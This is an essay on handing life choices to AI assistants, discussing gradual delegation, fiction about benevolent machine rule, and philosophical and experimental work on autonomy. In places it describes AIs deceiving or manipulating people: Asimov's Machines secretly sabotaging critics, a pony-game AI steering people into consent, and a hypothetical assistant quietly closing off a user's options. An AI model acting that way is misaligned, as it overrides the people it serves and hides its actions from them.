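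Doerfler's larger complaint is that Sunstein is too cautious. Sunstein would not let a default cast people's votes, because he thinks voters should be engaged and thinking. Doerfler replies that many voters follow their party or pick whoever seems likeable, and that a system that predicted their preferences might represent them better than they represent themselves. He also suggests letting a dating site pick a partner whom the user promises to date exclusively for a month. He is right that delegating a careless choice gives up little judgment. But he also says that defaults save effort only if people accept them somewhat unthinkingly. People who do so will have trouble noticing when a default has stopped suiting them.

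Sunstein's argument works well against forcing people to choose. It still relies on a modest version of the best-judge premise, because Ana has to judge when someone else will decide better than she would. That is often easier than making the decision herself, just as picking a good accountant is easier than doing one's own accounts. But some users treat AI as an authority, and their decision to delegate may reflect little more than misplaced trust.

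### Surrender by small steps

Suppose Ana never gives her assistant a standing order, but lets it plan her meals, then pay her bills, then manage her diary and answer routine messages. Later it decides which job adverts she sees and when she visits her sister. It asks her permission every time, she can end any arrangement, and they all go well. Ten years later the assistant decides most of what happens in her week, though she never decided that it should. Tocqueville feared control of small things for much the same reason.

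People who let an AI assistant make their choices can still take those choices back, but this gets harder as they hand over more. In a made-up example, a woman hands over forty areas of her life, one at a time. The first would take an hour to take back, and each later one would add an hour more than the one before, because the assistant plans her meals around her budget and her budget around her travel, and because she is out of practice. Taking everything back would take 55 hours after ten handovers and 820 hours after forty, or about twenty weeks of full-time work. The fortieth handover adds only one week to that total, and she doesn't expect ever to need to take anything back.

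Nozick's theory provides no basis for objecting, because Ana consented to every transfer. Feinberg's provides very little. He asks for stronger proof of voluntariness when a choice is riskier or harder to undo, and each of these choices was low-risk and reversible. One could apply his standard to all the transfers taken together, but he protects people's choices, and nobody chose the transfers as a package.

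Mill's argument against the slavery contract doesn't fit well either, because Ana never gives up her liberty in a single act. She also stays in the arrangement voluntarily, which Mill would count as evidence that she finds it at least endurable. That evidence gets weaker as leaving gets harder. If leaving would take twenty weeks, her staying shows only that she dislikes the arrangement less than she would dislike those twenty weeks. Mill's argument from development does apply, since her judgment could weaken a little with every handover, even if none of them was a mistake. He made a related point about the state, warning that every added function would spread its influence over people's hopes and fears.

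Dworkin and Sneddon can object to where Ana ends up, because they care about how far she rules her life as a whole. They have more trouble saying when she should have stopped. Dworkin mentions that before learning chess, he could have predicted that it would take up some of his free time and be hard to give up. He sees no case for anyone interfering, because chess was never going to put his whole way of life at risk. Each of Ana's handovers is like learning chess, in that none put her whole way of life at risk by itself. If forty handovers are too many, thirty-nine probably are too. Arneson, in his later work, could object only if her life had gone worse overall, and it may not have.

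Keeping it easy for Ana to take back her choices makes more sense than looking for a single handover to forbid. Humboldt's time limit would help. Every delegation would expire after a year unless Ana renewed it, though she might soon renew them all without reading them. A stronger rule would have her run one area of her life herself for a month each year, so that she stayed in practice and found out what she had stopped noticing. If the assistant imposed this rule, that would be what Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism. But Ana could ask for the rule at the start, while she still ran most of her own life, and tell the assistant to hold her to it. If in the seventh year she asked to skip the month because she was busy and everything was going well, the assistant would have to decide, as Odysseus's crew did, whether to follow the earlier instruction or the new one.

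## Stories of kind machines that run people's lives

Ana's forty handovers lead towards benevolent total management, in which a well-meaning system settles most of what happens in people's lives. Nobody has lived that way under an AI, but writers have imagined it for more than a century. Few of their machines are cruel, and most do roughly what their makers told them to. The stories differ over what is wrong with the result. One writer, whose favourable story is the best known of its kind, saw very little wrong with it.

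### From Forster to Asimov

E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) takes place underground, where each person lives alone in a small hexagonal room. The Machine supplies food, music, baths and medical care at the press of a button, and people spend their days swapping ideas and giving each other short lectures by video. Vashti, the main character, is content, though she would like a smaller bed. Mill thought a life was harder to fit to a person than a coat, and the Machine does not fit even beds to the people who use them. Beds are the same size all over the world, and providing another size would mean altering the Machine.

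Her son Kuno climbs to the surface through an old ventilation shaft. The Central Committee threatens to expel him into the outer air, which people believe kills everyone. He tells his mother that people created the Machine to do their will, but "we cannot make it do our will now". People have grown weak partly through disuse and partly through policy, since infants who look likely to be strong are killed at birth. When a passenger drops his book on the way to an airship, he feels his arm muscles to see how they have failed him, and leaves the book on the floor. Eventually the Machine breaks down, and nobody can repair it because nobody understands the whole of it any more. The people who depend on it die.

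In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), ten human World Controllers, rather than a machine, run society for stability and contentment. They grow people in bottles for particular jobs, stunt the lower castes before birth, train everyone to like the life they will have, and hand out soma, a drug that removes distress. By the Controllers' own standards, the system mostly works. One of them, Mustapha Mond, defends it by citing an experiment in which the Controllers settled Cyprus entirely with members of the most intelligent caste. Within six years the settlers were fighting a civil war, and the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond also suppresses a biology paper because it might lead readers to think that life has a purpose beyond happiness. Huxley's citizens might score well on measures of how autonomous people feel, but the Controllers chose their values.

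In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, which Astounding Science Fiction published in July 1947, small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town, promising to "Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Underhill, who sells inferior robots, orders one out of his house, but his wife has accepted a free trial and it will leave only if she asks. The humanoids soon put him out of business, take over the bank and rebuild his house with doors that he can't open himself. One tells him, "You have no choice, really," when he refuses to sign over his property.

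In Williamson's story, the humanoids' inventor, Sledge, is hiding above Underhill's garage. His discoveries had helped destroy a planet in a war, so he designed the humanoids to be safe from human meddling. He guarded against other people's selfishness but forgot that he might have made a mistake himself. The humanoids forbid science and most active sports as too dangerous, and they use drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery on people who remain unhappy. A man who had come to kill Sledge wakes from his operation smiling and whispers that he likes the humanoids.

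The humanoids may neither help nor hinder Sledge unless he asks, a protection that Underhill lacks. It lasts until Sledge becomes seriously ill. In Writing Atlas's summary of the ending, he has to accept their help to get treatment, and they then tell him that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their creator. His right to refuse their help protected him much less once nobody else could treat him.

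Williamson was partly answering Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots follow Three Laws. They may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and they must protect themselves unless that breaks either of the others. If preventing harm comes before obedience, a robot with a broad enough idea of harm has to disobey nearly everyone. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that Williamson's slogan makes much the same points as the laws. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, says Williamson looked at Asimov's vision of robots from a different angle.

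Asimov reached a similar point in *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), but was less sure that it was bad. Four giant computers, the Machines, plan the world's economy. Small faults appear, such as a steel surplus and delays to a Mexican canal. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing these deliberately, to remove their opponents from important jobs with as little harm as possible. They have extended the first law from individuals to humanity, and humanity would suffer if it lost them. They keep quiet because the truth would hurt people's pride. The world's leader objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had any, because economic forces, climate and war had always determined that future, and she thinks the change may be wonderful. She is right that nobody chose most slumps or famines, but the Machines, unlike those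 events, deliberately damage their critics' careers.

### The Culture and after

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks made the fullest attempt to imagine a good version of life under kind machines. He set ten books (1987 to 2012, according to Norman's *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*) in the Culture, a civilisation of some thirty trillion people. AIs called Minds, far more intelligent than humans, run its starships and help to run its Orbitals, the huge artificial rings where most people live. There is no money and nobody has to work. People usually live for three and a half to four centuries, can change sex at will, and have glands that release drugs on command.

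In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he wrote in the 1990s and put online in 2002, a computer bound by Asimov's laws learns to rewrite physical reality. Because it may not let anyone come to harm through inaction, it abolishes death without asking. People can then have almost anything except a permanent death. Caroline, an old woman whose youth the computer has restored, passes the time by having herself killed. She signs contracts under which the computer ignores her cries for help until she dies, then revives her. In the end, she and the computer's inventor persuade it to undo what it did.

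In the film *WALL-E* (2008), a company has sent people into space on a cruise while robots clean up a polluted Earth. Seven hundred years later, their descendants are still on board. They ride in floating chairs, talk through screens and can hardly stand. The ship's autopilot follows a secret order never to return, which the company's chief executive gave when he thought the clean-up had failed. When the autopilot keeps to the order even after a robot brings back a living plant, the captain tells it that he wants to live, not just survive.

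*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), an online novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about an AI built to run a *My Little Pony* game. Its designer gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI may not upload anyone's mind into the game without their consent, but it is extremely good at persuading people to agree. As more people upload, society outside the game collapses and staying there becomes harder. Those who upload become ponies permanently. The AI finds them friends and sets them problems at the right level of difficulty, and they are very happy. It later takes apart the Earth and then other planets for materials.

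### Separating the objections

| Story | Did people consent? | Can they leave? | Are they deceived? | Is the manager competent? | Who set its goal? | Do people keep their abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* | Perhaps their ancestors did | Briefly, with a permit; later not at all | They wrongly believe nobody can live outside | Until it breaks down | Its human builders | No |
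| *Brave New World* | Their training makes them willing | Only some dissidents, to islands | Yes | Yes | The Controllers | Most never develop them |
| *With Folded Hands* | Some accept a free trial | No | Yes | Yes | One inventor | They may not use most of them |
| *The Evitable Conflict* | To planning, but not to secret control | No | Yes, by silence | Yes | Engineers, though the Machines reinterpret it | Mostly |
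| The Culture | Most grow up in it | Yes, but without its technology | Sometimes | Yes, with some bad mistakes | Other AIs, within broad limits | Yes, though nobody needs them |
| *Prime Intellect* | No | No, not even by dying | Mostly not | Yes | One programmer | They have little use for them |
| *WALL-E* | Their ancestors booked a cruise | No | Yes | Yes, but on outdated orders | A chief executive | No, though they start to recover |
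| *Friendship Is Optimal* | Yes, after expert persuasion | Not after uploading | It manipulates them | Yes | One game designer | Yes, on problems made for them |

Several of these machines have the wrong goal. A better-worded instruction would have removed the ponies from *Friendship Is Optimal*, and a rule to reconsider when circumstances changed would have brought the ship in *WALL-E* home. These stories are good warnings against giving a powerful machine a careless instruction that nobody can later correct, but they don't show that people should refuse help from a machine with a good goal.

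Forster's story and *WALL-E* are about losing abilities, which could be bad for two reasons. The first is that the machine might fail. Forster's people die because they cannot look after themselves when the Machine stops. This is a reason to keep spare skills, as a sailor with satellite navigation might still learn to use a sextant, but it gets weaker as the machine becomes more reliable. The second reason is Kuno's, and it would apply even if the Machine never stopped. He taught himself to walk long distances and hang by his hands, and he thought people who couldn't do these things had lost part of themselves. His view is close to Mill's argument from development.

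Huxley's Controllers, Williamson's humanoids and Asimov's Machines all deceive people and give them no real way out. Very little of what makes Williamson's story frightening depends on the humanoids being better than people at everything. Suppose they told the truth, operated on nobody without consent, and gave everyone the protection that Sledge had, and human doctors were still in practice. Underhill's wife, who is delighted with her humanoid, could keep it, and Underhill could send his away and open his own doors. He would still have lost his business, but people already lose businesses to better competitors.

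A machine that is competent, honest and easy to leave would be a harder test of the case for human autonomy. Asimov's Machines are competent but secretive. The AI in *Friendship Is Optimal* asks people's permission, but steers them until they give it. Only the machines in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels come close to meeting all three conditions.

### The case for the Culture

Banks says in *A few notes on The Culture* (1994) that nothing in the Culture is compulsory. Anyone may call a vote on any issue, and every citizen affected, human or machine, has one vote. When the Culture voted to fight a war, the minority declared themselves neutral and took millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals with them, and many never rejoined. The Culture has no laws, only manners, which people enforce by, for example, not inviting offenders to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and is followed for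 life by a small robot to prevent another murder. Mill's principle would allow the robot because it protects other people.

The Minds also let people hurt themselves. In an interview with Roberts (2014), Banks discusses a character who falls while mountain climbing and lies in pain for a day, in a civilisation that could easily have kept her off the mountain. The humanoids would have prevented the climb. Banks also gives people's choices a part in correcting the society. If most citizens chose to spend their lives drugged, the humanoids would conclude that something was wrong with the citizens. Banks writes in his notes that the Culture would instead take this as a sign that something was wrong with reality, and try to make reality more appealing.

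Banks told Roberts that his books probably endorse the Culture too much, adding "La Culture: c'est moi", although he began the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, from the viewpoint of one of its enemies. He said that the Culture's technology is entirely at people's command, since nobody has to work to avoid starving. He meant only technology that cannot think or feel, and he grouped the Minds with the people who command it. In his notes, he writes that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has since based an argument against friendly superintelligence on the comparison with pets.

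The Culture does less well on honesty and on freedom to leave. In *The Player of Games*, a machine blackmails a champion game-player into a mission, and the Culture's agents hide from him that its real purpose is to bring down an empire. People who leave for another civilisation lose the Culture's technology, and its agents supervise their arrival so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. That is fair to the locals, but someone who leaves may lose several centuries of healthy life.

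Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, thought the main problem would remain even without the deceit and meddling. "The Minds in the Culture don't need the humans," he writes in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), "and yet the humans need to be needed." He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. He suggests that many readers would prefer a life with the same health, wealth and freedom but no Minds.

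Banks saw part of this problem when he wrote that people hate to feel useless, and that the Culture's humans would find a life of enjoyment slightly empty without also helping less fortunate civilisations. Yudkowsky replies that good works can't justify human lives if the Minds would do them better and faster. He adds that if the Culture's way of life is not worth having for its own sake, it should change. He proposes letting existing people gradually become more intelligent and then decide for themselves whether to create minds greater than their own.

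One commenter on the essay thought this only postponed the problem, because at least one person among six billion would want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow everyone else. Stopping that person would mean restricting one adult's choices so that others could go on feeling important. Another commenter thought people need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of reply. He says that if people can't have the Culture's benefits without the Minds, then the Minds are a drawback they have to accept, but they can still wish it were smaller.

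His criticism is more about importance than autonomy. A citizen of the Culture can use their own judgment to decide where to live, whom to love and when to die, without mattering to the history of the galaxy. Most people alive today are in the same position. Ana would not matter to the history of physiotherapy, but that is probably not a reason for her to stay in insurance.

Ana might mind more if machines could treat every patient better than she could. In the interview, Banks says that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling, even though they know almost any Mind could do it better. That seems right about art and climbing, but it works less well for physiotherapy, because Ana wants to be useful, and a patient who comes to her as a favour gives her little evidence that she is. Yudkowsky also complains that the Culture's challenges are mostly games with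 no lasting consequences. But its people still have friends and bring up children, and both have lasting consequences even if a Mind could give better advice about them.

*The Solved World*, an online essay, argues that a superintelligence could not preserve human autonomy by leaving some areas of life to people. If the system decides which choices they keep and how difficult those choices should be, it sets the terms of their freedom. The essay calls the areas left to them "enclosures". The argument applies to *Friendship Is Optimal*, whose AI picks each pony's problems. It applies to the Culture only if the Minds could overrule the citizens' votes whenever they liked. Banks says machines usually carry out what the citizens decide, but he never explains what would stop the Minds if they refused.

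### Whether stories are evidence

None of these events happened, which is the obvious objection to treating the stories as evidence. Yudkowsky made that objection himself in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), where he complained that people discussing AI cite films such as *The Terminator* as if they were precedents. Authors choose events that make a good plot. A story about a machine that helped people for three hundred years without trouble would be hard to sell, so the number of stories in which kind machines go wrong is little evidence of how often real ones would. Forster foresaw something like video calls, but that is no evidence that he was right about the collapse, even though an essay in UnHerd calls his story "a chilling prophecy".

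In *Amputation of Destiny*, an imaginary critic uses this objection to dismiss the Minds' sneakiness as "mere fictional evidence". Yudkowsky accepts the point and asks what people would want if the Minds behaved perfectly. People can answer that without predicting how real machines will behave, just as they can consider Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them any experiences they liked, without believing that engineers will build one. Such thought experiments test whether people value anything besides the benefits they are assumed to receive. Banks made a similar claim for fiction when he told Roberts that stories and games are "rehearsals for life".

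This is a good defence of a carefully built case, but most stories change several things at once. Williamson's involves dishonesty, lack of consent, enforced safety and brain surgery, so a reader's disgust could be a response to any of them, or to his humanoids' blind steel eyes and purring. Even when an author insists that a machine is kind, readers who have met many treacherous machines in other stories may not believe it, and may object to a betrayal that isn't in this one.

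Readers' reactions may also come from what they are used to. Vashti finds the idea of walking on the surface disgusting because she grew up with the Machine. A reader who grew up choosing their own job may recoil from the Culture for no better reason. It would be unfair to discount her approval of the Machine because of her upbringing but treat the reader's disapproval of the Culture as insight.

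Stories may still influence what people build. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all named Banks as preferred reading. If these men take the Culture as a model, it matters whether they admire its wealth, its Minds or its people's right to leave, because these are separate things.

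Pairs of stories that differed in only one respect would test values better. One could describe the Culture twice, first as it is and then with a council of wise humans doing everything the Minds do, equally well. Readers who disliked both versions would be objecting to having someone else run their society, while those who disliked only the first would be objecting to machines, or to being so thoroughly outclassed.

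## Whether choosing is good in itself

Two versions of Ana's life could differ only in whether she chooses her new career herself. In the first, she weighs the physiotherapy course against her insurance job and picks the course. In the second, before she has decided, her assistant wins her a place at the college and persuades her employer to close her post, so that retraining is the only sensible option left. She would have picked the course anyway, and she never finds out what the assistant did. From the first day of training, the two lives are identical, including the patients she treats and how proud she is when she qualifies. If the first life is still better, choosing has some value apart from what it leads to.

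This test is easy to get wrong. People often work harder at things they picked themselves, so a reader may imagine the second Ana giving up sooner, even though the example rules that out. She must also feel the same in both lives, or the comparison will partly measure felt autonomy. And choosing may add something to a life when the person chooses well, but nothing when they choose to join a gang of thieves. One pair of lives can therefore show that choosing sometimes matters, but not how much it matters in general.

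### Autonomy as part of a good life

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz made the best-known case for preferring the first life. He described autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. He thought this required the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, by which he meant freedom from other people's coercion and manipulation.

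Raz used two imaginary people to explain what makes options adequate. One is a man who has fallen into a pit with plenty of food and can decide only things like when to eat and when to sleep. The other is a woman who shares a small island with a dangerous animal and has to spend every moment trying not to be eaten. Neither has much control over what kind of life to lead, because his choices are all trivial and hers are all about survival. An assistant that let Ana choose her lunch but not her career would leave her in a position much like the man's, even if it gave her many lunches to choose from.

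The second Ana lacks independence because her assistant closed off the alternatives. It would also have violated her independence if it had left them open but manipulated her into ignoring them. Raz thought manipulation could damage autonomy without removing any options, because it can distort how someone reaches a decision.

Raz thought autonomy was valuable only when people used it to pursue something good, so the fact that somebody might choose a bad option is no reason to keep it available. He still opposed criminalising harmless vices, partly because prison takes away nearly all of a person's choices in order to block one. That objection would not apply to an AI assistant that blocked one option and left the rest alone, though the assistant would still be interfering with the person's independence.

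Raz also did not think every good life had to be autonomous. He argued that in societies where people choose their own jobs, homes and spouses, they can do well only by running their own lives, but that people in other societies have lived well without doing so. Suppose that in fifty years most people let AI systems plan their careers, and that schools and employers have adapted. Raz's argument might then no longer show that Ana needs to plan hers. To use the argument against such a change, people would first have to explain why a society where people make their own choices is worth keeping.

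James Griffin gave autonomy a less central role. In *Well-Being* (1986) he listed it as one of several things that make a life go better, along with accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relationships. On a view like this, Ana might reasonably give up some control over her life for a better chance of accomplishing something, just as she might give up some enjoyment.

In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), Thomas Hurka tried to explain what choosing adds. He argued that somebody who picks one option out of ten is responsible for more than somebody who has only that option, because the first person has also rejected the other nine. The first Ana is responsible both for being a physiotherapist and for no longer being an insurance clerk, whereas the second Ana did not turn insurance down. This is a real difference between two otherwise similar lives, though it is less clear why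 it makes one of them better. Rejecting thirty-nine nearly identical courses does not seem to add much to a life, so Hurka's view needs a way to count important alternatives for more than trivial ones.

### Scanlon's reasons for wanting a choice

T. M. Scanlon asked why people want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. In lectures in 1986, and again in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he identified three kinds of reason and thought their strength varied from one decision to another.

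A choice has instrumental value when it makes a good result more likely. Scanlon's example is ordering from a menu, where a diner's choice is usually a good guide to what they will enjoy. If the diner knows nothing about the cuisine, a friend who knows it may order better for them. Ana's choice of career has this kind of value only if she predicts her future better than her assistant does.

A choice has representative value when the result expresses something about the person who made it. Somebody buying an anniversary present wants it to come from their own feelings and memories, even if a professional shopper would find something the recipient liked more. Similarly, Ana's decision to leave a secure job to treat patients expresses how much she wants to be useful. If her assistant brings the move about instead, she may do the same work just as well, but her being there expresses much less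 about her. The assistant cannot remove this loss by predicting her values more accurately, just as the shopper cannot remove it by learning more about the couple.

Choice has symbolic value because refusing someone a choice can imply a judgment about them. Adults in many societies usually pick their own careers and spouses, so overruling one adult suggests that this person is less competent than the rest. Scanlon thought people could reasonably want to avoid that implication even if they would have chosen badly. How far his point applies to AI depends on who else the AI overrules. If an assistant overruled only Ana, she could take it as an insult. If similar assistants overruled everybody, including surgeons and judges, nobody could infer that Ana was less competent than her neighbours, though they might all feel demeaned by the arrangement.

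Scanlon's account explains why people happily let software choose a route but might mind if it wrote their wedding vows. Making the choice themselves has almost no representative value for the route but a great deal for the vows. Ana's choice of home insurance is like choosing the route, and her choice of career is closer to writing the vows. When an adviser judges better than she does, her own choice loses much of its instrumental value but keeps most of its representative value.

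### Autonomy as only a means

Hedonists, who think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, have to say that Ana's two lives are equally good, because they feel the same. They can explain why many people disagree by pointing out that choosing for oneself usually leads to better experiences, so people learn to value it and may keep doing so even when the experiences are stipulated to be identical. This is plausible, but a similar explanation could be given for almost anything people care about. It shows how people could come to value choice mistakenly, but doesn't establish that valuing it is a mistake.

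People who think welfare consists of getting what you want give a different answer. If Ana wants to pick her own career, the first life is better for her because she gets something she wants. If she only wants the right career and doesn't care how she gets it, the lives are equal. The value of choosing depends on her continuing to want it, so an assistant that gradually stopped her from caring about choosing could remove that value without frustrating any wish she still had. For this reason, many who hold this view count only the wishes that people form freely or would keep if they were well informed.

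Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, argues that the state should often stop people from making bad choices, because people are bad at getting what they want. She would ban cigarettes, limit how much people can borrow, and make restaurants reduce their portions. She does not want to impose better goals on anyone, and she rejects the idea that some ways of living are better than others regardless of what people want. She imagines somebody about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. If he refused to believe a warning, she would grab his arm, and she thinks smokers are making essentially the same kind of mistake.

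Conly thinks paternalism is justified whenever its benefits outweigh its costs, including the resentment of the people it restrains, and she exempts no area of life in principle. She doesn't think this is disrespectful, because it cannot be disrespectful to estimate people's abilities accurately. She is less impressed by nudges, which she says bypass people's reasoning and still let many of them go on smoking. She also rejects Mill's fear that people will lose their judgment if others protect them from mistakes. Citing Aristotle, she argues that people get better at making good decisions by making them, even under guidance. The example of a child learning the piano with a teacher supports her, but a ban on cigarettes teaches less, because it leaves people nothing to decide.

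Ana's career is one of the decisions Conly would leave alone. Her reasons are practical:

- Nobody knows enough in advance to tell who will succeed. Twelve publishers turned down J. K. Rowling's first Harry Potter book, and some people are happy in work they are not especially good at.
- People can usually correct a poor choice of career themselves, and some need to try a job and fail at it before they can accept a different one.
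- Many people value the process of finding their own work, so taking it away would cost them something even if they ended up in a better job.

A sufficiently good AI would remove the first reason. It would also weaken the second if it could convince Ana in advance that she would fail, since she would then save three years and most of her money. Only the third reason does not depend on ignorance, but it depends on what people happen to value. Conly makes the same argument about romance. She says people in Western cultures value it enough to put up with many failed marriages, but that this could change, since romance mattered much less when people chose a spouse a few centuries ago.

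She also says that her view gives nobody the right to rule. Everyone shares the same weaknesses in reasoning, so these cannot justify giving one group power over another, and she wants a democratic government to make the rules. This argument works well against rule by a human elite, but it would not work against rule by an AI that lacked those weaknesses. Under her theory, any objection to such an AI would then have to rest on costs and benefits alone.

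### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a famous argument against hedonism, Nozick (1974) imagined scientists who could stimulate a person's brain so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank. Every two years the person would come out to choose more experiences from a large library, but while in the tank they would not know it. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that they want to do things rather than just seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that nobody built for them.

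Nozick then imagined two more machines to make up for what the experience machine lacked. A "transformation machine" would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. A "result machine" would produce in the world any result that they would have produced. The result machine is the closest of the three to Ana's assistant. If it did Ana's work for her, her patients would really recover, just as they would have if she had treated them, but she would have contributed nothing. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. In 1989 he added that a person in the experience machine would make no choices, and that one of the things people want to be real is "our actually (and freely) choosing".

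A refusal to plug in is weak evidence about the value of choosing in particular, because somebody in the tank also loses their real friends and holds false beliefs about nearly everything. Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher who published experiments on the machine in 2010, doubted that it was good evidence even about the value of reality. He reversed the question. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a man comes to the door, apologises for a mix-up, explains that the reader's whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether they would like to be unplugged.

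De Brigard gave different groups of about 24 students different accounts of the life waiting outside the machine. Only three of 24 chose reality when told they would be in a maximum-security prison. Roughly half chose it when told nothing about that life, and no more did when told they would be multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared mainly about reality, more of them should have left the machine, and if they cared mainly about pleasure, more should have chosen the life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that many people prefer to keep the life they have, which psychologists call status quo bias. He still gives this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), along with people's dislike of risk.

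His groups were small, and nobody in them answered Nozick's original question. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put that question to first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 of 79 (84 per cent) preferred reality. He then rewrote the story to remove distractions and asked what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it. The share preferring reality fell by 40 percentage points. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, attributes 16 of those points to removing the distractions, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to splitting Boris's past between the machine and reality.

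Two of Weijers's surveys allow an accidental comparison that bears directly on choosing. In the 2011 version of the Boris story, Boris still made autonomous decisions inside the machine, and 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) thought he should connect. In the later version he only felt as though he made them, and a little over half thought he should connect. Weijers didn't set out to compare the two wordings, the students were different, and a gap this small could easily be chance. Some readers may also have missed one changed sentence in a long story. Still, if most people thought real choice was essential to a good life, taking it away from Boris should probably have changed the result more.

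The philosopher Basil Smith explained De Brigard's results differently. He argued that people who leave the machine lose their friends and everything familiar, and that it is quite rational to want to keep those things. Weijers later found some support for this. Of 140 Americans, 42 per cent said that they should accept a permanent place in a machine. When he told another 101 people that their friends and family had all entered machines of their own, 68 per cent said that they should accept. Apparently, many people who had seemed to refuse the machine because they valued reality did so to keep their relationships.

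These results weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't show that hedonism is true. Almost a third of people in the last survey turned the machine down, even though it offered much more enjoyable experiences and simulated versions of everybody they loved. A majority in a survey also doesn't settle what makes a life good. Nozick thought contact with reality mattered whether or not people wanted it, so he could reply that those who chose the machine were making a mistake, and hedonists can say the same about those who refused.

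### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure the value of choosing by finding out what people will give up for it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran a laboratory experiment in which one participant could keep the right to choose between projects or hand it to a partner. Whoever held the right picked a project and decided how much costly effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. The two participants often earned most from different projects.

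The person who held the right to decide had to name the lowest effort from their partner for which they would give it up. At that level, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive. Each option amounts to a lottery, with known chances of known payments. In a separate part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues offered participants the same lotteries with no decision attached and measured how much certain money each was worth to them. Someone who cared only about money would value the two lotteries equally.

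On average, people insisted on a lottery worth about 17 per cent more to them than the one they got by keeping control before they would give it up. If keeping the decision was worth £100 as a plain gamble, they typically held out for about £117 before they let someone else decide. The method compares each person's choices with that same person's attitude to risk, so a dislike of gambling can't explain the gap.

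Ferreira's *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* reports similar experiments in France and Japan on why people behave this way. The experiments tested whether people wanted power, independence from other people, or self-reliance, and only self-reliance was a significant motive in either country. If that holds outside the laboratory, people may mind handing decisions to a machine about as much as to a person. Someone who only disliked another person's control might mind the machine less.

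We can't tell whether choosing is good in itself from what people will pay to do it. Bartling and colleagues call the extra 17 per cent intrinsic because the money at stake in the experiment cannot explain it. People may pay part of it because they enjoy being in charge or fear regretting somebody else's mistake, and a hedonist would count choosing for those reasons as a means to a pleasant life. People also pay for things that do them no good. Conly's example is lottery tickets. Some defend them as buying a chance to dream, but she thinks nobody would dream about winning if they grasped the odds.

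The amount people would pay to keep a decision also depends on their wealth. A rich person might pay more than Ana even if keeping the decision is worth no more in their life. And the citizens of *Brave New World* would pay nothing to choose their own jobs, because the Controllers trained them not to want to. Preference theorists can take these payments more seriously than other theorists can, since they think that what people want largely determines what is good for them, but even they would worry about wants that somebody else had instilled.

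### Choice as a right

Suppose Ana would pay £50 to make a certain decision herself. Making her £51 better off would not by itself entitle someone else to make it for her. Her neighbour also has to ask before borrowing her car, even if the loan would help him more than it would inconvenience her. If the decision belongs to Ana, she can refuse to sell it, and its price is what she would accept to give it up rather than the £50 she would pay to keep it.

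Feinberg compared an adult to a sovereign state. A country violates another's sovereignty by landing even one soldier on its beach, even if the soldier only picks up litter. Similarly, he thought that a small and helpful interference still violated a person's right to rule themselves. He agreed that choosing usually serves people's good, but he did not base the right on this. If people had a right to choose only when they chose well, they would need somebody else's approval for every choice. Conly argues against his list of what the right covers, which includes what people put in their bodies and how they use their property.

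A defender of the right can accept that Ana's two lives are equally good and still say that the assistant wronged her in the second by treating her decision as its own to make. In Seana Shiffrin's account, which Ben-Moshe discusses, part of paternalism is substituting one person's judgment for another's. The assistant did this regardless of how good its judgment was.

The position is hard to justify without falling back on the value of choosing. If its defenders say that Ana should have such a right because ruling one's life is part of living well, they are relying on Raz's view again. If they say instead that respect for persons requires it, Conly will ask why respect should mean watching someone ruin their life. They can answer that respecting an equal means accepting that she may decide what risks to take, and that grabbing a man's arm to stop him from drinking antifreeze is different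 because he doesn't mean to drink it. This answer deals with the antifreeze case but not with Arneson's young smokers, who know that they may come to regret smoking.

### What a better judge could outweigh

If autonomy is one good among others, the benefits of better judgment can outweigh it. Ana might lose something when her assistant overrides her, but she would gain overall if it saved her from a large enough mistake. The gain needed would be small for her home insurance and large for her career, where her choice expresses much more about her. Raz's view makes overriding her harder to justify, because he thought people did well by succeeding at worthwhile goals that they had willingly taken up. If Ana never took to the career her assistant imposed, she would miss much of the expected gain. Overriding her could still be justified in some cases, and each improvement in the assistant's judgment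 would add to them.

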